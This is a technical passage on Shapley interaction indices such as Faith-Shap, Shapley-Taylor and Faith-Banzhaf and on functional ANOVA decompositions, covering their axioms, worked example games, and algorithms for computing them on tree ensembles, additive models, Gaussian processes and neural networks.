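$$\sum_{0 < |S| < d} \mu(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

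while adding up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. *InstaSHAP* credits this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues, and Kernel SHAP relies on it. The weights favor very small and very large sets. With 11 features, a set of one or ten features weighs 126 times as much as a set of five or six. Most of that difference only offsets the much larger number of medium-sized sets. All the one-feature sets together weigh three times as much as all the five-feature sets.

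The weights cannot be arbitrary, because some choices violate the dummy axiom. Suppose there are three features and $v$ is 1 when the first two are known and 0 otherwise. The formula for $\mu$ gives single features and pairs the same weight for three features, and the best fit is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If single features had twice the weight of pairs, the best fit would be 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, which gives the third feature credit even though it never changes $v$.

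### Extending the fit to groups

Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, who proposed the index in *Faith-Shap*, added terms for groups of up to $n$ features to the formula:

$$v(S) \approx \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le n} E_T$$

$E_T$ is included only if every member of $T$ is known. A pair contributes $E_{ij}z_iz_j$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are on-off variables, so the right side is a polynomial of degree $n$ in these variables. The explanation is the set of coefficients that fit best.

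They call an index faithful if it comes from such a fit for some choice of weights. The weights must be positive, and only the empty and full sets may have infinite weight, which means that the formula has to be exact there. Their theorem states that exactly one faithful index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. It is called Faith-Shap, and its weights are

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} \quad \text{for } 0 < |S| < d, \qquad \mu(\emptyset) = \mu(N) = \infty$$

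These are the weights that produce the Shapley values, and at order 1 Faith-Shap is the Shapley value.

Linearity holds for any weights. Symmetry requires the weight of a set to depend only on its size. Efficiency requires the two infinite weights, which force $E_\emptyset = v(\emptyset)$ and make the coefficients sum to $v(N)$. The dummy axiom then determines the weights for the sizes in between.

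Where Dhamdhere and colleagues added the interaction distribution axiom to make their index unique, Tsai and his co-authors require a best fit. The single-term game for three features shows the difference at order 2. If each feature gets $a$ and each pair gets $b$, efficiency requires $3a + 3b = 1$. The true value is 0 for any one or two features, while the formula gives $a$ for one feature and $2a + b = a + 1/3$ for two. Single features and pairs have equal weight here, so the fit minimizes

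$$a^2 + \left(a + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2$$

The solution is $a = -1/6$ and $b = 1/2$. The formula is 1/6 too low for one feature and 1/6 too high for two. The Shapley-Taylor choice, $a = 0$ and $b = 1/3$, is exact for one feature and 1/3 too high for two, so its total squared error is twice as large.

### The closed form

By linearity, the general solution follows from the single-term games. In terms of the Möbius transform it is

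$$\mathrm{FS}_n(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{n-|S|}\,\frac{|S|}{n+|S|}\binom{n}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > n}} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{n}}{\binom{|T|+n-1}{n+|S|}}\; m(T)$$

for non-empty groups $S$ of at most $n$ features. The sum covers the components too large to list. If there are none, the fit is exact, as *TT-FSI* (2026) also notes.

At order 2, a component of $t \ge 3$ features gives each of its pairs and each of its features the following shares:

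$$\text{pair: } \frac{6}{t(t+1)}, \qquad \text{feature: } -\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}$$

As $t$ grows, the Faith-Shap totals for a component worth 1 never go beyond 3 for the pairs and −2 for the single features. For a 20-way component, these totals are about 2.7 and −1.7, compared with 10 and −9 for n-Shapley values.

The values of the largest listed groups are also weighted averages of discrete derivatives. The Taylor series behind the Shapley-Taylor index used $D_S(p)$, the expected discrete derivative of $S$ when each other feature is known with probability $p$. Each of the three indices averages $D_S(p)$ over $p$ with a different weight. For pairs at order 2, the weights are:

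| Index | Weight on $p$ | Average $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | $2(1-p)$ | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | $1$ | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | $6p(1-p)$ | 1/2 |

Faith-Shap gives the most weight to cases where about half of the other features are known. Nobody has found a similarly simple expression for its lower-order values, as Fumagalli and colleagues noted in *SHAP-IQ*.

Splitting each group's value equally among its members turns a Faith-Shap explanation back into ordinary Shapley values. Any index that satisfies the four axioms has this property, because all members of the group in a single-term game end up with equal totals. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved a stronger result in *PolySHAP*: the split recovers the Shapley values whichever groups the fit includes. In the three-way single-term game, for example, a fit that adds only the pair $\{1,2\}$ to the individual features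 gives that pair 1 and the features −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Splitting the pair's value gives each feature 1/3, the correct Shapley value, even though the pair leaves out feature 3.

### Faith-Banzhaf

The simplest weighting counts all $2^d$ sets equally. The resulting index is called Faith-Banzhaf because at order 1 it gives the Banzhaf values. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman had already studied this equal-weight fit in 1992.

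Faith-Banzhaf satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but it replaces efficiency with a rule about merging. If two features always appear together and we treat them as one, the merged feature should get the sum of their separate values. At higher orders, the same rule applies to the largest listed groups that contain one of the two. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Banzhaf is the only faithful index that satisfies these axioms and the merging rule when there are at least three features. Its values for the largest groups equal the Banzhaf interaction index.

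Without efficiency, the formula can be wrong even for the prediction it is supposed to explain. In the three-way single-term game at order 2, the fitted constant is 1/8, each feature gets −1/4 and each pair gets 1/2. With all three features known, the formula gives 7/8 instead of 1.

### The eleven-person game

To compare the indices, Tsai and his co-authors imagine eleven people who can work on a task. Each person contributes one unit, but the task needs at least two people, and any two of them fail to cooperate with probability $p$. The payoff is

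$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |S| \le 1 \\ |S| - p\binom{|S|}{2} & \text{if } |S| \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

They argue that a good explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$. The second-order values are as follows.

| Index | Person, $p = 0.1$ | Pair, $p = 0.1$ | Person, $p = 0.2$ | Pair, $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
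| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0, so the 55 pairs share the whole payoff. At $p = 0.1$ the payoff is 5.5 and each pair gets 0.1, which is positive even though people in this game get in each other's way. At $p = 0.2$ the whole group earns 0, so every Shapley-Taylor value is 0, even though five people would earn 3. The Faith-Shap values give a prediction of about 2.86 for those five people.

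The game suits Faith-Shap unusually well. Apart from the eleven one-person sets, $v$ is a polynomial of degree 2, so a second-order fit was almost certain to do well. Its worst error is for one person working alone, where it gives 0.95 instead of 0 and the Shapley-Taylor index is exact. The comparison also uses the Shapley interaction index without the correction that makes its values add up to the value of the full group. The corrected values, called n-Shapley values, are 0.5 per person at both levels of $p$, with 0 per pair at $p = 0.1$ and −0.1 at $p = 0.2$. They give 1.5 for five people at $p = 0.2$, which is better than 0 but only half of the true value.

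### The wind-turbine game

The second example is a family of eleven that already owns one wind turbine. Each member can decide to manage a turbine, which brings in 3 units of revenue. Building $x$ turbines costs $x + 2\log(x+1)$, so each additional turbine is cheaper than the one before. If only one member takes part, there is no building cost, because that person can use the existing turbine. (The printed value function has the wrong sign in front of the logarithm, but the published results match this cost.)

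| Index, order 2 | Each member | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | −0.29 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.55 | −0.12 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1.65 | 0.09 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.19 | 0.09 |

Since building gets cheaper, Tsai and colleagues expect members to reinforce each other and count the negative pair values as mistakes. The profits fit this expectation from the third member on, with the third adding 1.42 and the eleventh adding 1.83. But one member alone earns 3, while two together earn only 1.80 because they have to pay for both turbines, so the discrete derivative for two members on their own is −4.20. A negative pair value correctly describes the start of this game, and a small positive one describes the rest. Faith-Shap's pair value is positive because most sets have more than two members, but its formula then underestimates a single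 member's profit, giving 1.20 instead of 3.

### The three indices side by side

Two simpler games show how the indices differ without favoring a quadratic formula. In the first, one four-way component equals 1 and all others equal 0. The second is the majority vote among three features described earlier. All values are for explanations of order 2.

| Index | Four-way term, per pair | Four-way term, per feature | Majority of three, per pair | Majority of three, per feature |
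|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| n-Shapley values | 1/3 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | 0 | 1/3 |

For the four-way term, Faith-Shap is much closer to n-Shapley values than to the Shapley-Taylor index. For the majority vote the two are identical.

The majority-vote objection that Dhamdhere and colleagues raised against the Shapley interaction index therefore applies to Faith-Shap too. For a pair, $D_S(p) = 1 - 2p$, which is positive below one half and equally negative above it. Both indices weight $p$ symmetrically around one half, so the positive and negative values cancel and the interaction is zero. The Shapley-Taylor index is nonzero only because it gives more weight to small $p$.

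The same thing happens for a majority vote among any odd number of features. Switching every feature to its opposite state reverses the result of the vote, and the Faith-Shap weights are the same for a set and its complement. The best quadratic formula must have the same symmetry, so it can't contain any pair terms. The zero is correct in the sense that adding pairs doesn't improve the fit. But the fit is still poor. With three features, the formula gives 2/3 for any two of them, where the true value is 1. A Faith-Shap explanation should therefore include its remaining error.

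Their other objection, about negative main effects, also applies to Faith-Shap. In the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, second-order Faith-Shap gives each feature $1 - c/6$ and each pair $c/2$, the same as the n-Shapley values.

Unlike the second-order Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap distinguishes a majority vote among nine features from a rule that requires all nine. It assigns each pair of features 0 under the majority vote and 1/15 under the rule that requires all nine.

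### Is it the natural extension?

Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Shap the "natural" generalization of the Shapley value. They prefer the least-squares property to the recursive and interaction distribution axioms because the Shapley value already has it. This is an advantage, since the same fit with the same weights gives the Shapley values at order 1 and the explanations at every higher order.

The drawback is that the numbers change with the chosen order. The table shows how Faith-Shap divides a four-way component worth 1.

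| Order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | |
| 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | | |
| 3 | 1/20 | −1/5 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A feature's value is positive, then negative, then slightly positive, and finally zero. These changes reflect nothing new about the game and occur for the same reason that the slope in an ordinary regression changes when we add a squared term. It would be wrong to read −1/5 as "this feature lowers the prediction", because adding a feature never lowers the payoff in this game. The coefficient only makes sense together with the pair terms it offsets.

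Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, list this dependence on the order as a disadvantage. Tsai and his co-authors consider it a strength, since an index that divides a fixed total must depend on which groups can share it. They are right that some dependence is unavoidable, but the Shapley-Taylor index confines it to the largest groups, although its fit is worse.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* also weakens the claim that least squares leads only to Faith-Shap. It proves that the Shapley interaction index for pairs solves a least-squares problem of its own, provided there are at least four features:

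1. Fit the Shapley values and subtract their formula from $v$.
2. Fit what remains with one number per pair. A pair lowers the formula by half its number when exactly one of its members is known, and has no effect when both or neither are.

The second step uses different weights. Sets of 2 to $d-2$ features get weight $1/\binom{d-4}{|S|-2}$, and the weights for sets of 1 and $d-1$ features grow without limit. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are the pair values of the Shapley interaction index. Adding the results of the two steps gives the second-order n-Shapley formula. For interactions among three or more features, Fumagalli and colleagues have only a conjecture supported by numerical checks, and it needs an extra correction for very small and very large sets.

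An advantage of this approach is that each higher order keeps the earlier fit and adds to it. But the weights change between steps, and they come from the formula for the Shapley interaction index itself, so the result describes that index more than it gives a reason to use it. Faith-Shap still extends the least-squares view more directly. Someone who starts from random orders or from the component formula would have equally good reasons to call another index natural.

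*InstaSHAP* proves that, for the observational value function, order-$n$ Faith-Shap is enough to answer every question about a class of models only if no model in the class has components of more than $n$ features. The paper adds that the index cannot show whether an interaction comes from features that work together in the model or from correlated features that carry the same information.

### Choosing an index

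For strong interactions between two features, the choice of index may matter little. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model they used to classify film reviews from their first two sentences. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but the pair had a value of 0.818. Fumagalli and colleagues used second-order n-Shapley values and found the same pattern for "never" and "forget" in another review. Both examples were selected for display, so they show that the indices can find an obvious interaction, but not how often the indices agree.

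When larger components matter, the indices give different numbers because they measure different things. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues describe the right extension of the Shapley value as an open question, and a single answer seems unlikely.

Suppose the lender's model uses ten features. If the lender wants to know how much income and payment history reinforce each other on average, as it learns the other facts in random order, it should use the Shapley interaction index. The n-Shapley values measure the same thing for the largest groups listed, but adjust the values for smaller groups so that all the values add up to the score. If the lender wants to know what income contributes with nothing else known and no interaction mixed in, it should use the Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 or higher.

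Faith-Shap is the best choice if the lender wants a short formula that approximates the score for applicants with incomplete files and is exact for a complete one. If every combination of missing entries is equally likely and the formula need not be exact for a complete file, Faith-Banzhaf will have the smaller average squared error.

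## Computing components and interaction indices

Every index the lender might choose is computed from the same table, which gives the value function for each set of known features. Filling in the table takes a lot of computation because it has $2^d$ entries for $d$ features, or 1,024 for ten features, 32,768 for fifteen and more than a billion for thirty. Under the interventional rule, nearly every entry is also an average, so the model has to run on many comparison cases. Using a fixed reference input avoids the averaging but doesn't reduce the number of sets.

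The number of feature sets is multiplied by the number of data points averaged over for each set. Bordt and von Luxburg decomposed a model of commuting times with ten features, which gives 1,024 sets. In their most careful run, they averaged over all 133,549 people in the training data for each set, so one explanation took about 137 million model evaluations.

The remaining arithmetic takes little compute. We compute the Möbius transform one feature at a time. For every set that contains the feature, we subtract the entry for the same set without that feature. This takes 5,120 subtractions with ten features, and each interaction index is then a weighted sum of the results.

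### Too few samples create false interactions

The averages are usually estimates from a sample, and their errors carry over into the components. Bordt and von Luxburg studied this with a checkerboard function, whose output is 0 or 1 depending on the color of the square that contains the input. On an ordinary board, one coordinate alone gives no information about the color. In the $k$-dimensional version, if each axis has an even number of squares and the data cover the board evenly, the average prediction stays at 1/2 until all $k$ features are known. The function therefore has a constant of 1/2, one $k$-way interaction of ±1/2 and no other components.

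They estimated the components of such functions with ten input features, using 100 to 1,000,000 samples for each average. They recovered the three-way interaction precisely when they used enough samples, but false lower-order effects appeared when they used too few. For the seven-way board, they could reliably detect the interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractically large number of samples.

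The seven-way case is much harder because a component's error grows with its number of features and there are more false components to add up. With $n$ samples, the typical error of each average is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A component of $j$ features combines $2^j$ averages with alternating signs, and on the checkerboard their errors are uncorrelated, so the component's typical error is $\sqrt{2^j}$ times as large. Seven features have 126 smaller groups, while three features have only 6. The table gives the expected sum of the absolute values of these false effects if the same sample is used for every set.

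| Samples per average | Three-way board | Seven-way board |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.19 |

The true interaction has size 0.5 in every case. Even with a million samples, the false effects on the seven-way board add up to more than a third of that size.

Components can be easier to estimate for trained models. For a nearest-neighbor classifier on the commuting data, 500 samples per average produced false effects of orders 4 and 5, some of which vanished with 5,000 samples. Using all 133,549 samples instead of 5,000 hardly changed the bar chart of effects by order. The main effects were already precise with 500 samples, but many of the small higher-order components were still imprecise with 5,000. A chart that sums many components can therefore be reliable even when the estimates of individual interactions are not.

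### Splitting tree ensembles into small pieces

If we know how a model is built, we can often avoid computing averages for most of the $2^d$ sets of features. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of a boosted model with two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and another that splits on features 3, 4 and 5. Decomposing the whole model at once takes 31 averages, one for every set of known features except the full set. But the decomposition is linear, so we can decompose each tree separately and add the results. The first tree takes 3 averages and the second takes 7, so we need only 10. We also never have to estimate the joint distribution of more than three features.

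The trees in this example are two splits deep, so each final prediction, called a leaf, depends on at most two features. The interventional decomposition therefore contains no three-way component, even though the second tree uses three features.

Hiabu and colleagues wrote software for xgboost, a popular implementation of boosted trees, and for random planted forests, another tree method that adds up low-dimensional functions. They object that Tsai and his co-authors assumed a model's interactions could involve all its features when they called exact interaction values impractical. *Faith-Shap* does make an exception for value functions of low order, for which exact computation takes polynomial time. For example, if a model has 50 features and no component involves more than three, we only need $v$ for the 20,876 sets of up to three features, out of about $10^{15}$ sets in all. The exact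 approach becomes impractical when the trees are deep, because the number of components grows exponentially with their order.

### Exact interactions of any order for trees

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, work at the level of single leaves. When a split uses an unknown feature, their algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, weights each branch by its share of the training examples, as the standard version of TreeSHAP does.

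Suppose a leaf predicts 100 points for applicants with a high income and a flawless payment history. Half of the training examples take the high-income branch, and 40% of those then take the flawless-history branch. When nothing is known about an applicant, the leaf contributes $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 20$ points. Learning that the applicant has a high income replaces the factor 0.5 with 1, which multiplies the contribution by 2. Learning that the history is flawless multiplies it by 2.5.

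These multipliers, written $q_j$, give the Möbius transform of the leaf directly. If $r$ is the contribution with nothing known, then

$$m(S) = r \prod_{j \in S} (q_j - 1)$$

Here the constant is 20, the main effects are $20 \times 1 = 20$ and $20 \times 1.5 = 30$, and the interaction is $20 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 30$. They add up to the leaf's 100 points. A feature that is not on the path to the leaf has $q_j = 1$, so every component containing it is zero.

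For an interaction index, we also have to average discrete derivatives over all sets of the other features on the path. The weights depend only on the size of the set, so we only need the sum of the products of multipliers for each size. These sums are the coefficients of the polynomial $r\prod_j (q_j + y)$. For a leaf with ten features on its path, 11 coefficients replace 1,024 separate products. TreeSHAP-IQ updates such polynomials in one pass through the tree and can compute the Shapley interaction index for groups of any size. It also extends to the other indices that are weighted sums of discrete derivatives.

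Muschalik and colleagues applied it to a model of California house prices. For one house, latitude had a positive Shapley value, but most of that value came from the interaction between latitude and longitude. The prediction depended on the house's exact location, which neither coordinate gives by itself.

The results are exact only for this value function. Under it, one feature's Shapley value can vary with another feature even in an additive model, as an earlier example showed, so it can also produce interactions that the interventional rule would not. Muschalik and colleagues credit Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci with an algorithm for pairwise interactions under the interventional rule.

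### Estimating the generalized functional ANOVA for trees

Trees also help in estimating the generalized functional ANOVA, which is difficult because it depends on the joint distribution of the features. An earlier algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues required knowing that distribution, but the algorithm in Bénard's *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) requires only a data sample.

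For each tree, TreeHFD uses all the thresholds at which the tree splits each feature to divide the feature space into a grid. It then solves a least-squares problem to find components that are constant within each cell and satisfy zero-average constraints. For example, an interaction between income and payment history must average zero over the people in each income interval and over the people in each payment-history interval. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the sample size. Summing the components over all trees gives the components of the ensemble.

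Because the trees have different grids, the components of the whole ensemble satisfy the orthogonality condition only approximately. Bénard proves that the error is small if the data density varies little within each cell.

Bénard also argues that the result holds when some combinations of feature values never occur, because every leaf contains at least one training example. This argument is incomplete because the grid is finer than the leaves. Consider a tree that splits first on $x_3$, then on $x_1$ in one branch and on $x_2$ in the other. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, every leaf can contain many training examples, but we cannot determine from the data how to divide the main effect between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

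In experiments on simulated and real data, Bénard found that the decomposition behind TreeSHAP was close to the generalized functional ANOVA but noisier, and that it sometimes mixed main effects with interactions. This gives TreeSHAP values a clearer meaning, although the evidence is empirical. For models other than trees, Ferrere and colleagues reduce the task to estimating coefficients in their explicit basis.

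### Additive models and Gaussian processes

The same piecewise approach works for any model that is a sum of small terms. In *Shapley Values of Structured Additive Regression Models*, Dubé and Marchand (2025) present STAR-SHAP, an algorithm for additive models with interactions of any size. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of features in an interaction but does not depend on the total number of features. For example, a term with four features has 16 subsets, however many features the model has. They also propose a new family of models with interactions beyond pairs, since such models are rare in practice.

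A model can even contain all $2^d$ components and still allow fast computation, as Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, show. A Gaussian process predicts a new case by comparing it with the training examples, and it also reports how uncertain the prediction is. In their version, each component is a weighted sum over the training examples, where each example contributes a product of similarity scores, one per feature in the component. All components of order $q$ share one scale factor $\sigma_q^2$. The expected Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

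$$\phi_i = \sum_{n} \alpha_n\, k_{n,i} \sum_{q=0}^{d-1} \frac{\sigma_{q+1}^2}{q+1}\, e_{n,q}$$

where $\alpha_n$ is the weight of training example $n$, $k_{n,i}$ is its similarity to the new case in feature $i$, and $e_{n,q}$ adds up the products of the similarities over every group of $q$ other features. The division by $q+1$ is the usual equal split.

We can compute $e_{n,q}$ without listing the groups. For the numbers 2, 3 and 4, the products of pairs add up to $6 + 8 + 12 = 26$. We can also get this from the sum of the numbers, 9, and the sum of their squares, 29, because $(9^2 - 29)/2 = 26$. Newton's identities extend this shortcut to groups of any size, and the total number of operations grows with the square of the number of features.

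In tests on synthetic data with 22 features, the method computed an explanation in 0.62 seconds, while listing every group of features took more than 2,600 seconds. With 25 features, listing every group did not finish within five hours, but the method handled 100 features in a few seconds. It also gives the uncertainty of each Shapley value. In a model of buildings' energy use, two features had similar expected Shapley values, but one was much less certain.

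The value function sums the model's components whose features are all known. These components average to zero over each feature's marginal distribution, so the method treats unknown features as independent of each other. This differs from the interventional rule when the unknown features are correlated.

### Sampling feature sets

Neural networks usually have no such structure, so analysts evaluate a sample of feature sets. The simplest method adds the features in random orders, as in the definition of the Shapley value. This method is inefficient for interactions. For the Shapley interaction index, each random order gives information only about pairs of features that are adjacent in that order, which is 14 of the 105 pairs when the features are 15 words.

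SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses every evaluation for every group. It relies on rewriting an interaction index as a sum over all sets $T$:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \bigl[v(T) - v(\emptyset)\bigr]\,\gamma\bigl(|T|,\,|T \cap S|\bigr)$$

The weight $\gamma$ depends only on the size of $T$ and on how many members of $S$ are in $T$. For a pair, the weight is never negative if $T$ contains both features or neither, and never positive if $T$ contains exactly one. A single evaluation of $v(T)$ therefore updates the estimates for all pairs. There are few very small or very large sets, so SHAP-IQ evaluates as many of them as the budget sensibly allows and samples only from the sizes in between.

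The estimates are unbiased, and their variance can be estimated from the same sample. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 words and on 50 images divided into 14 regions. It was more accurate than random orders for the Shapley interaction index and, on the reviews, for the Shapley-Taylor index. For Faith-Shap, fitting a regression to the sampled sets worked better on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ did better on 30-feature synthetic value functions, each a sum of 50 single-term games. They conclude that no method is best in every case.

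Using only the very small and very large sets, without the random part, often worked surprisingly well. This removes the sampling noise but introduces a bias that more careful sampling would avoid. Fumagalli and colleagues preferred this version for charts of interactions by order.

### How many evaluations regression needs

The regression method for Faith-Shap works like Kernel SHAP but fits a polynomial instead of a linear formula. It draws feature sets with probabilities proportional to their weights. *Faith-Shap* reports how many evaluations this method needed to bring the average squared error of the pair values below 0.001, and compares it with sampling random orders for the other two indices. The tests used film reviews of 15 words and bank-marketing data with 17 features.

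| Index | Estimator | Film reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | Regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | Random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Any index, exactly | All feature sets | 32,768 | 131,072 |

An average squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03. That is accurate enough to find interactions as strong as the one between "Never" and "forgot" in the earlier example.

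Tsai and his co-authors count these results as an advantage of their index, but the comparison changes both the index and the estimator. The regression also included a penalty that pushes small coefficients toward zero, which helps if most pairs hardly interact. SHAP-IQ's success with the other two indices suggests that random orders caused at least part of the gap. The common error target is also not equally strict for all three indices, because the Shapley-Taylor index gives pairs the smallest shares of a larger interaction, which makes the same absolute error relatively larger.

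These inputs were also short. With 17 features, a second-order explanation has 153 numbers to estimate. For a 200-word text, it has 20,100, and including triples adds another 1.3 million. An ordinary regression needs at least as many evaluations as unknowns, so longer texts require either grouping words into phrases or assuming that most interactions are zero.

### Training a model to output Shapley values

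Another way to save time is to do most of the computation once, during training. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a neural network to output the Shapley values for any input. Training minimizes the weighted squared error that defines Shapley values, averaged over many inputs and feature sets. Explaining a new input then takes a single run of the network.

*InstaSHAP* replaces this network with an additive model whose components have at most $k$ features. Its training loss is

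$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\,v_x(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} g_T(x_T)\Bigr]^2$$

where $S$ is a random set of known features, drawn with the Shapley weights. Ordinary training of an additive model compares only complete predictions, so it cannot settle how to divide them between main effects and interactions. Here, a component counts only when all its features are known. The main effect of income therefore has to predict well when the lender knows income but not payment history, which limits what can move into the interaction. Once training is complete, splitting each component equally among its features gives the Shapley values.

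InstaSHAP uses the observational value function, under which the first feature's Shapley value in $x_1 + x_2$ also depends on $x_2$ if the features are correlated. An InstaSHAP model with only main effects cannot capture this dependence, because its output for the first feature depends on $x_1$ alone, but a model that includes pairwise interactions can. On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP.

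The limit on order matters more when the original model depends on strong interactions. The table compares neural networks with additive models on three data sets. The bike-rental figures are normalized squared errors, where lower is better, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | Neural network | Main effects only | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
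| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photos (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For the first two tasks, a few low-order interactions were enough to match the network. Bike rentals, for example, follow a different daily pattern on workdays and days off. For the bird photos, the additive model with interactions could combine information within blocks of three by three image patches, but still fell 18 percentage points short of the network. The interactions it missed may span distant parts of the image or involve more patches at once.

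*InstaSHAP* recommends such a comparison as a test of whether to trust Shapley values for a given task. A large gap is a useful warning, but as the paper acknowledges, it could also mean that the additive model was badly trained. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can contain interactions that don't improve its accuracy. A better test, which the paper also suggests, is to check whether the additive model reproduces the network's predictions.

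## How much interaction trained models contain

A model of ten features can have up to 1,013 interaction components, and Shapley values report none of them separately. How much this hides depends on how large the components are in the models people train. Bordt and von Luxburg measure this with the average order of a model's interventional components, weighted by their absolute size:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_S |S|\,|f_S(X_S)|\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_S |f_S(X_S)|\bigr]}$$

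If we leave out the constant, an additive model scores 1 and the three-way checkerboard scores 3. For the applicant with main effects of 10 and 20 points and an interaction of 20, the same calculation gives $(10 + 20 + 2 \times 20)/50 = 1.4$.

One study compared four kinds of classifier (a GAM without interactions, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbor classifier) on data sets covering commuting times, incomes, credit risk and iris flowers. The GAM did fairly well on all four, though on the more complex data sets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbor classifier contained many interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. A model can therefore contain many interactions that do not improve its accuracy.

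This is probably because the classifier averages the 80 most similar people in the commuting data, and similarity depends on all ten features at once. For one person, the largest main effect was 0.25 and the largest pair component only 0.07. But there are 45 pairs, and their absolute values add up to about 0.6, compared with 0.69 for the ten main effects. Another 968 components involve three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that the classifier is still easy to explain by showing the neighbors it used.

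The measure adds absolute values, so many tiny components can outweigh a few large ones, and estimation errors increase it. The measure also depends on the scale of the prediction. A classifier that is additive in the log-odds has a value of 1 on that scale, but generally more than 1 if we explain its probabilities.

### Features that act mainly through others

A feature can have no main effect and still matter a great deal. Hiabu and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict bicycle rentals and found that whether it was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, people rented more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. These differences roughly cancel over the day, so the partial dependence plot for working days is flat.

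Shapley values give the working day some credit at a particular hour, but they assign half of the pair component to the hour. There was also a three-way interaction, in which temperature changed the daily pattern more on days off than on working days. Such interactions can also affect accuracy. In the InstaSHAP comparison, an additive model of hourly rentals matched a neural network's accuracy only when it included them.

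Fumagalli and colleagues explained the variance in the predictions of boosted trees trained on California house prices. They compared each feature's pure effect, which excludes its interactions, with its full effect, which includes them in full. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, which they attribute to interactions that mainly involve latitude and longitude.

Correlation could account for part of that gap. In an additive model $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, the pure effect of the first feature on the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(f_1)$, while its full effect is $\mathrm{Var}(f_1) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1, f_2)$. If the two curves have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the pure effect is 0.04 and the full effect is 0.24, even though the model has no interactions. The negative interaction reported between latitude and longitude must also come partly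 from correlation, because a pair's share of the variance can't be negative when the features are independent.

### How much variance the low orders explain

Ferrere and colleagues' experiments with the generalized functional ANOVA show how much of a model's output remains if we keep only main effects, or only main effects and pairwise interactions. The table gives the share of the variance in each model's predictions that the retained components reproduced. The number in brackets is the highest order retained.

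| Data set | Boosted trees | Neural network | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 92% (2) | 91% (2) | 96% (2) |
| California house prices | 86% (2) | 88% (1) | 89% (2) |
| Census income | 91% (1) | 94% (1) | 90% (1) |
| Electrical grid stability | 89% (2) | 95% (2) | 99% (2) |
| Diabetes | 85% (2) | 99% (2) | 97% (2) |
| Superconductors | 86% (1) | 89% (1) | 88% (1) |

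An explainable boosting machine is an additive model built from small trees. Here it includes only main effects and ten pairwise interactions, so the 11% of variance missing for its California model must be estimation error. The missing share was only three points higher for the boosted trees on the same data, though they were up to ten splits deep. Much of the variance that low-order components appear to miss may therefore be estimation error.

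The diabetes figures are weaker evidence than the others because that data set has 768 people and the method selected from 741 candidate basis functions.

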